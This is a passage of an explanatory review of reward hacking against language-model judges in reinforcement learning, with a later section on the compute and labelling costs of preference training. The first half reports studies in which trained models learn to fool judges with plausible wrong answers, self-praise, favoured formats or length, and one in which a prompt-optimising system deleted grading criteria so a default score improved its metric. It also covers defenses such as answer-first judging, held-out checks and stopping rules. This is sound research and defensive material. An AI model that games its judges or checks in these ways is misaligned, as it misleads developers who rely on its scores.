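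In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning with separate, fixed judges in 12 pairings of small policies and judges. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than four points in average accuracy. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy missed a real improvement when trained with the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

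Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of the same size could differ widely. With the smaller policy, the number of wrong answers accepted rose by 37% of the largest possible increase for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by 85% for an OLMo judge of the same size. Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so judges in other setups might be harder to fool.

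### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F. Subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − a) · F − a · M.

At the end of one of Zhou's runs, a was about 0.20, F was 0.906 and M was 0.035, which gives a gap of 0.725 − 0.007 ≈ 0.72. Since F can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a for any judge. That limit follows from arithmetic, but the experiments show how close the gap came to it, which in this run was 0.72 out of a possible 0.80 or so.

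| Setting | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The risk that training will make wrong answers look right instead of correcting them is greatest on tasks that a model mostly gets wrong, because it produces more wrong answers there. These are also the tasks where developers would most like the model to improve.

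Hacking does not always occur even there. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, which started at 24% accuracy. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no change in accuracy. In the other two the pass rate did not rise, so a single run could have shown either result.

### Why a panel of judges still passed most wrong answers

One precaution is to have models from different developers judge each answer and accept it only if they all agree. Zhou did this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and the panel still accepted an average of 65% of the trained model's wrong answers across three runs. The lowest rate in any run was 55%.

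| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three agree | 43.8% | 55.2% |

A panel helps most when its members make unrelated mistakes. If the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted only 24% of the wrong answers at the start (0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764), but they actually accepted 44%. Zhou explains that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training then made the answers look more plausible, which raised all three rates, although only the Qwen judge had taken part in the training. By the end, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

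Training against the whole panel made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. For a larger Qwen judge not used in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen judge could solve 93% of these problems itself, so it had the knowledge to reject the wrong answers. Zhou found that seeing a proposed answer made it more likely to agree. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject when in doubt, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question sample. This fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one.

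A judge that works this way can accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. As a training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false gains in the score, but accuracy stayed flat.

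The remedy requires a judge that can solve the task and a final answer that a program can match. Zhou's experiment suited it unusually well because the policy's errors came largely from the suppressed reasoning and the judge could still solve nearly every problem. On harder programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Having the judge answer first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong. The method also doesn't extend directly to essays or advice, where two good answers rarely match.

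### When accuracy rises first and collapses later

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got much better results at first on the same maths questions. They let Qwen3-4B-Base reason before answering, then asked the same model whether the answer was correct. The reward was the log probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers.

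As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model's reasoning became formulaic and less relevant to the question, and it repeatedly asserted that its answer was right. Zhou's limit does not prevent this. At 90% accuracy the gap can't exceed ten points, but the limit loosens as accuracy falls, and here the training itself lowered accuracy.

Averaging the rewards from four different models made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Stopping training early avoided it, but the judge remained just as easy to exploit. Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable throughout the long run, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor what the judge accepts as correct, so a trick that works on the remaining questions no longer earns a consistent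 reward. Kimi K2's critic got a similar correction by continuing to learn from problems with verifiable answers.

The 1% figure comes from one model on school mathematics, so other tasks may need more. Even so, collecting a few hundred known answers takes little work compared with labelling a whole dataset.

### What a model picks up from its judge

A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Models earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Training with a lenient judge led the models to answer every question, so the researchers also tried stricter judges.

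After training with one strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B stopped naming the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It could name 187 of these capitals before training, but afterwards it refused to give 98% of them. Among the 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered only 12 about such capitals, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the knowledge.

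Strictness alone caused part of the loss. The model lost half of these capitals when trained with a grader that rejected answers at random and made it say "I don't know" equally often. Yue and Vance isolated the effect of the 12 verdicts by setting them by hand for a more lenient grader. The model refused to name 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

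The damage did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Models trained with the judges refused about as many questions they knew the answers to as models trained with random rejections, but their refusals were concentrated in particular kinds of question.

Wrong answers that a judge had rewarded mostly did not carry over from their training questions to new ones. This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that the model produced more convincing mistakes on new questions. The short answer format may explain the difference, since a few words leave little room for persuasion. Yue and Vance did find that habits of form carried over, and training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

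How soon a model learns to exploit a judge's weakness depends on the weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge, so that an answer earned an extra half point if it had a certain feature. They tracked the original judge's score separately while training Qwen3-4B. The table shows the training step at which the biased and original scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

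| Feature that earned a bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| A tone of blessing | no hacking | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A fixed format | 301 | no hacking |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The model found a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality. Self-praise took longest because it was rarer in good answers than in bad ones. A run with no visible hacking after 400 steps can therefore still develop it later, and the two settings without hacking might have done so with more training.

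The damage was largest on the tasks the model had trained on. Training with the original judge raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such a decline might not show up on a general chat benchmark. The model trained on instructions with the bonus scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, up slightly from 10.3, although its instruction-following score had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

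### Length as a warning sign

The answers from Yuan and colleagues' model may have grown so long partly because the judge preferred longer ones. Geng and colleagues trained two models on the same answers, one with GPT-4o's preferences as labels and the other with labels based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences gave answers about 200 characters longer.

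Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers padded with text that didn't improve them. Three preferred the longer version, a Claude model preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. All five preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Developers therefore need to test the judge they intend to use.

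A taste for short answers can also get out of hand. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model write more like people speak. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs, and DPO shortened the model's answers far too much. Limiting the difference within each pair to 30 characters did not solve the problem, because conversational writing also tends to be brief. The remedy was to add a term that raised the probability of the chosen answer directly:

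DPO loss − w · (1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x),

where y is the chosen answer and |y| is its length. With w = 0.1, the answers returned to the intended length and kept their spoken style. With w = 0.3 the length recovered, but the style disappeared.

Subtracting a penalty for length is simpler, but it can replace the length bias with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing a bias from preference training and found that none reported enough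 evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend measuring several features at once, on answers from the trained model.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Many studies report that language models overrate their own writing. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) point out that a model may score its own answers higher because they are better, so a fair test must compare its scores with human scores or other trusted judgments. Some models also underrate themselves. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% relative to other judges.

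*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates bias from quality by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text.

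Style is a plausible reason that models prefer their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. The models chose different requirements, but the shared list kept the wording the same, and the judges' preference for their own sets disappeared. It returned when the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true.

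In a self-rewarding loop, this bias matters most when the pairs also include answers from another model, because the judge may reject a better answer whose style is unfamiliar. It can also distort the final evaluation if the same model is the judge.

### Monitoring a training run

Monitoring starts before training. The developer keeps a set of questions with known answers out of the training data, runs the judge on the starting model's answers to them, and records the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Multiplying that share by the share of all answers that are wrong gives a rough measure of risk. In Zhou's main experiment the measure was 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51, and Zhou found that it ranked the settings by how badly they later failed. The developer should also count the correct answers that the judge rejects for each kind of question, as Yue and Vance advise. If the judge rejects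 most of the correct answers to one kind, the model is likely to stop solving questions of that kind.

The software around the judge needs testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ones. It once deleted the grading criteria. The judge's output became unreadable, the software filled in a default score of 3, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi's system changed only prompts, not weights, but a training loop could fail in the same way. It is safer to count unreadable judgments separately and never turn them into scores. Wahi also plants test cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect result reveals cheating.

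After each round, the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the known answers. In this invented example there are 500 questions.

| Round | Judge's pass rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 50% | 30% | 900 |
| 1 | 68% | 58% | 31% | 960 |
| 2 | 77% | 59% | 49% | 1,150 |
| 3 | 86% | 55% | 73% | 1,600 |

Wahi's system warns when the training score rises and the held-out score does not, which here would happen in round 3. The share of wrong answers accepted gives an earlier sign. It jumps by 18 points in round 2, while accuracy rises by only one point, less than the sampling error of about two points. Answer length also starts to climb in round 2, but it isn't reliable alone, since the hacked answers became shorter in Zhou's Qwen runs and longer in the Gemma runs.

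Accuracy should be measured on held-out questions and on the model's most likely answers. In Wang's experiments, accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of 12 pairings. In the cases Wang checked, it rose mostly because the samples had become less varied, and the model's most likely answers had hardly improved.

Open-ended tasks have no known answers, so people need to compare a random sample of answers from successive rounds without knowing which round each came from. A second judge from another family can cover more answers, but it is better at revealing problems than at confirming improvement. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated trained models with a stronger judge that was not used to supply the training rewards. This judge exposed the hacking when the training judge scored answers without reasoning. Models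 trained with a reasoning judge learned to write misleading answers that also fooled the stronger judge and a separate benchmark's judge. Before training, both kinds of training judge had agreed with the stronger judge about equally often, so their level of agreement did not predict the failure.

A developer should set the stopping rule before training begins. A reasonable rule is to stop when a round raises the judge's pass rate without raising accuracy by more than the sampling error, or when the judge accepts a clearly larger share of wrong answers. In the example, training would stop after round 2 and the developer would keep the model from round 1. Choosing a model this way slightly favours whichever one happened to do well on those 500 questions, so the developer should measure the chosen model's final accuracy on a second set of questions that was not used to choose it.

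## What the methods cost

A developer who trains on human preferences pays mainly for labels. Self-rewarding removes most of that cost, but the model has to write several answers to each prompt, a judge has to score them, and the hardware needs enough memory for every model involved. Developers also have to tune the settings and check the results.

### One round, call by call

Yuan and colleagues had the model write four answers per prompt and grade each answer three times. The first self-rewarded round produced 3,964 preference pairs, which required at least 15,856 answers and 47,568 gradings. The second produced 6,942 pairs, which required at least 27,768 answers and 83,304 gradings.

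The real totals were higher because the loop dropped any prompt whose best and worst answers tied. If a fifth of the prompts had ended in a tie, the first round would have needed about 59,500 gradings. Training was short by comparison. One pass through the first round's data takes about 250 steps at 16 pairs per step, so the model wrote roughly 190 gradings per training step.

The number of judge calls depends heavily on how the judge works. For eight answers to one prompt, the options are:

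| Scheme | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Grade each answer once | 8 |
| Grade each answer three times | 24 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 |

Doubling the number of answers to 16 doubles the first two figures but raises the last two to 120 and 240. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, still compares answers in both orders to get more precise labels, though this takes more computation. Repeating judgments can add even more calls than the choice of scheme. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, grading seven answers 11 times each took 77 calls, and comparing the judgments could take another 110, for a total of up to 187 calls per prompt, compared with 12 for Yuan and colleagues.

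Using fewer pairs does not necessarily reduce the number of judge calls. Mohsin and colleagues graded 3,600 original solutions, eight for each of 450 problems, which is enough to order all 12,600 possible pairs. Training on 5,830 pairs instead reduces training steps but not grading, and the revised solutions in some of those pairs also had to be written and graded.

Using an outside judge adds a charge for every answer scored. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers each, that means 80,000 answers. Kou and colleagues reduce this to 10,000 outside calls by asking the stronger, more expensive model for one answer per prompt and having the small model do the scoring. The total amount of scoring doesn't fall, because the small model has to score nine answers per prompt, including the stronger model's.

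### Why written judgments cost more

A language model can read a whole answer in one pass, but it needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Providers therefore usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed cost breakdown. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations ending in two possible answers, and Qwen3-32B compared each pair 32 times. For 105,882 pairs about helpfulness, the writing cost $15.56 at July 2026 prices, while the judging cost $1,052.67. Qwen3-32B read about 280 tokens and wrote about 390 per judgment on average, and the tokens it wrote accounted for three quarters of the judging cost.

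A single judgment matched the majority of the 32 judgments about 92% of the time, so using one judgment per pair would have changed about 8% of the labels and cost about $33.

A reward model scores an answer without writing any text. It normally gives the same answer the same score each time, so repeated votes add nothing. At the same price per token read, one pass over all the pairs would cost about $9.

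| Scoring 105,882 pairs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 32 written judgments per pair | $1,053 |
| One written judgment per pair | $33 |
| One pass without writing | $9 |

The implicit reward also needs no written judgment. Scoring an answer takes one forward pass through the policy and one through the reference model, so the 16 answers that DICE samples for each prompt take 32 passes. Both methods first require training a model on preferences, the reward model for one and the DPO model for the other.

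### Stored pairs, fresh answers and online training

Training on stored pairs usually takes the fewest computing resources. The developer generates and scores the answers once, and can also calculate the reference model's probabilities in advance so that only the policy has to stay in memory during training. A developer who trains on fresh answers each round has to repeat the generation and scoring, but can still do them separately from training.

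Fully online reinforcement learning needs new answers before each update. Matrenok and colleagues explain that developers therefore have to run text generation alongside training, which adds cost and complexity. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, also trains a value network to predict the reward. In a common setup, a model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen copy needs two. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 128 gigabytes in training and 16 when frozen, excluding the memory for the text being processed.

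REBEL, which fits the gap between two scores, needs two answers per prompt but no value network. *REBEL* compares the method's time and memory use with that of other methods on A6000 GPUs, using 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time. DPO with fresh answers took about as much time and memory as REBEL and won 63.1% of the time. DPO on stored pairs took less of both but won only 53.7%. PPO won 67.4% but was slower than REBEL and needed more memory. REBEL therefore saves computing relative to PPO by dropping the value network, not by using score gaps instead of labels.

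Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, timed several methods on 7,500 maths problems, using four H100 GPUs and Qwen2.5 models. Memory is peak use as a share of the memory available, and accuracy is the 7B model's score on MATH500.

| Method | 1.5B: hours | 1.5B: memory | 7B: hours | 7B: memory | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
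| PPO | 10.8 | 43% | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 42% | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 10.3 | 63% | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 6.9 | 42% | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2% |

REBEL was again faster than PPO, but this time it used the most memory, because each update processed two answers together. It ran out of memory when the researchers allowed contexts of 16,384 tokens. Answer length may explain why the two studies' memory results differ, since two long solutions can take up much more memory than two short summaries, which need little compared with a value network.

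A*-PO, Brantley and colleagues' own method, fits one answer at a time. It estimates the normalising term β log Z from eight stored answers per problem, then needs only one new answer per problem at each step. Such estimates can fail badly when scores have no upper limit, but here every score is 0 or 1. The researchers used a β of 0.5 for the estimate, which makes exp(r/β) either 1 or 7.4, and a much smaller β for training.

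QRPO avoids online generation but needs reference answers to turn scores into ranks. Matrenok and colleagues used one for each of the 98,000 prompts in Magpie-Air and three for each of the 61,135 in UltraFeedback, about 183,000 in total. For 2,641 programming problems they used 20 each, or about 53,000 programs, and tested each program on up to 100 cases. DPO on the same stored answers would not need reference answers. But if the model trains on its own answers anyway, those can also serve as the reference answers, which removes most of the extra computation.

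### Tuning can cost more than training

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each method, 216 of them chat models, using eight GH200 GPUs per training run. They saved five versions of each model and tested each version three times. With about 1,000 validation prompts, choosing the best settings for one method required about 15,000 answers from each chat model, or 3.2 million from all 216.

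Tuning takes less compute with stored data because every run can use the same answers and scores. Nine runs on the data from Yuan and colleagues' first round could share its 47,568 gradings. If each run generated and graded its own answers, the nine would need about 428,000 gradings. Losses that use scores can add a constant to tune, such as one that sets how much to trust the ratings. Trying five values of that constant with each of nine other settings raises the number of runs from nine to 45.

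The judge also needs tuning, and according to *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), the expense has mostly limited developers to tuning simple choices, such as which model to use, rather than the prompting strategy, output format and temperature. Leaving out the prompting strategy may not be worth the savings, given how much the wording of the instructions changed the judge's accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' test.

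### The price of a label

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues use an estimate of $1.30 per human-labelled pair, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. Their model-labelled pairs cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the answers.

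Simpler labels cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about 0.1 cents. Quality control can make human labels much more expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a language task where crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard some workers' responses after paying for them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Experts cost even more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, a six-minute comparison would cost $50.

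Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and model labels at equal budgets. For helpfulness, $100 pays for 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 model-labelled ones. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that model-labelled data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human-labelled data never gave better results at the same budget. With $13,000 of human-labelled data, two of the three models beat their best results from model-labelled data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

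The datasets also contained different answers, so this is not a clean test of whether humans or models should do the labelling. The budgets also leave out the cost of training. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 model-labelled pairs. Two passes over the data take 96 DPO steps for the human-labelled pairs and over 12,000 for the model-labelled pairs. All the experiments together used about 9,650 hours on A40 GPUs. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, that would cost about $4,800, more than the $3,193 spent on the two model-labelled datasets.

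### When continuous scores are nearly free

If a reward model or a self-rewarding loop has already scored the answers, using those scores in the loss takes almost no extra work. The remaining work is tuning and obtaining any extra reference answers.

If a dataset contains only human labels, adding ratings to 10,000 pairs means having people rate up to 20,000 answers. At an assumed $1 per rating, that would cost up to $20,000, or half as much if the method can train with half of the ratings missing. A model could generate 20,000 judgments for about $6 at Banerjee and colleagues' average price, but the scores would then reflect the model's preferences rather than people's.

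In a new dataset, labeling two answers takes one comparison or two ratings, so ratings save work only when each prompt has several answers. Matrenok and colleagues argue that ratings are also easier to collect from people, while Pukdee and colleagues take the opposite view. Ratings lose some of their advantage if people need longer to give a consistent rating or if several people have to rate each answer.

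### Paying to check the result

Automatic checks are a small part of the total. Yuan and colleagues compared two models by having GPT-4 judge their answers to 256 prompts in both orders, which takes 512 calls. AlpacaEval takes another 805, and each check by Claude 2 during training takes 253. Together these equal about 3% of the number of gradings in the first round, though each call may have cost more because it went to an outside model.

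As a warning sign that requires no judge, Banerjee and colleagues measured the share of answers that stopped in the middle of their last sentence. When they raised the budget for one model's helpfulness data to $1,000, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% and the model's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. The measure was less useful for models trained on human summaries, which often lack a final full stop. The researchers recommend running a full evaluation when the share rises sharply.

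Human checks cost much more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which extends a small set of preference labels to a larger dataset, estimates that checking all of its results would take about 20,000 human judgments. At $1.30 each, that would cost $26,000. The researchers instead collected 250 judgments for each of six comparisons, which would cost about $1,950 at the same price.

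With 250 judgments, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That was enough to confirm one result, a 76% win rate, but many of the gains reported for new losses are only one or two points. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,500 judgments, or $3,250, which is three times what Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness dataset cost to generate and label. Getting a second judgment on each comparison would double the price, but it may be necessary, because two of the researchers agreed on only 60% of the 50 pairs of summaries they both judged.
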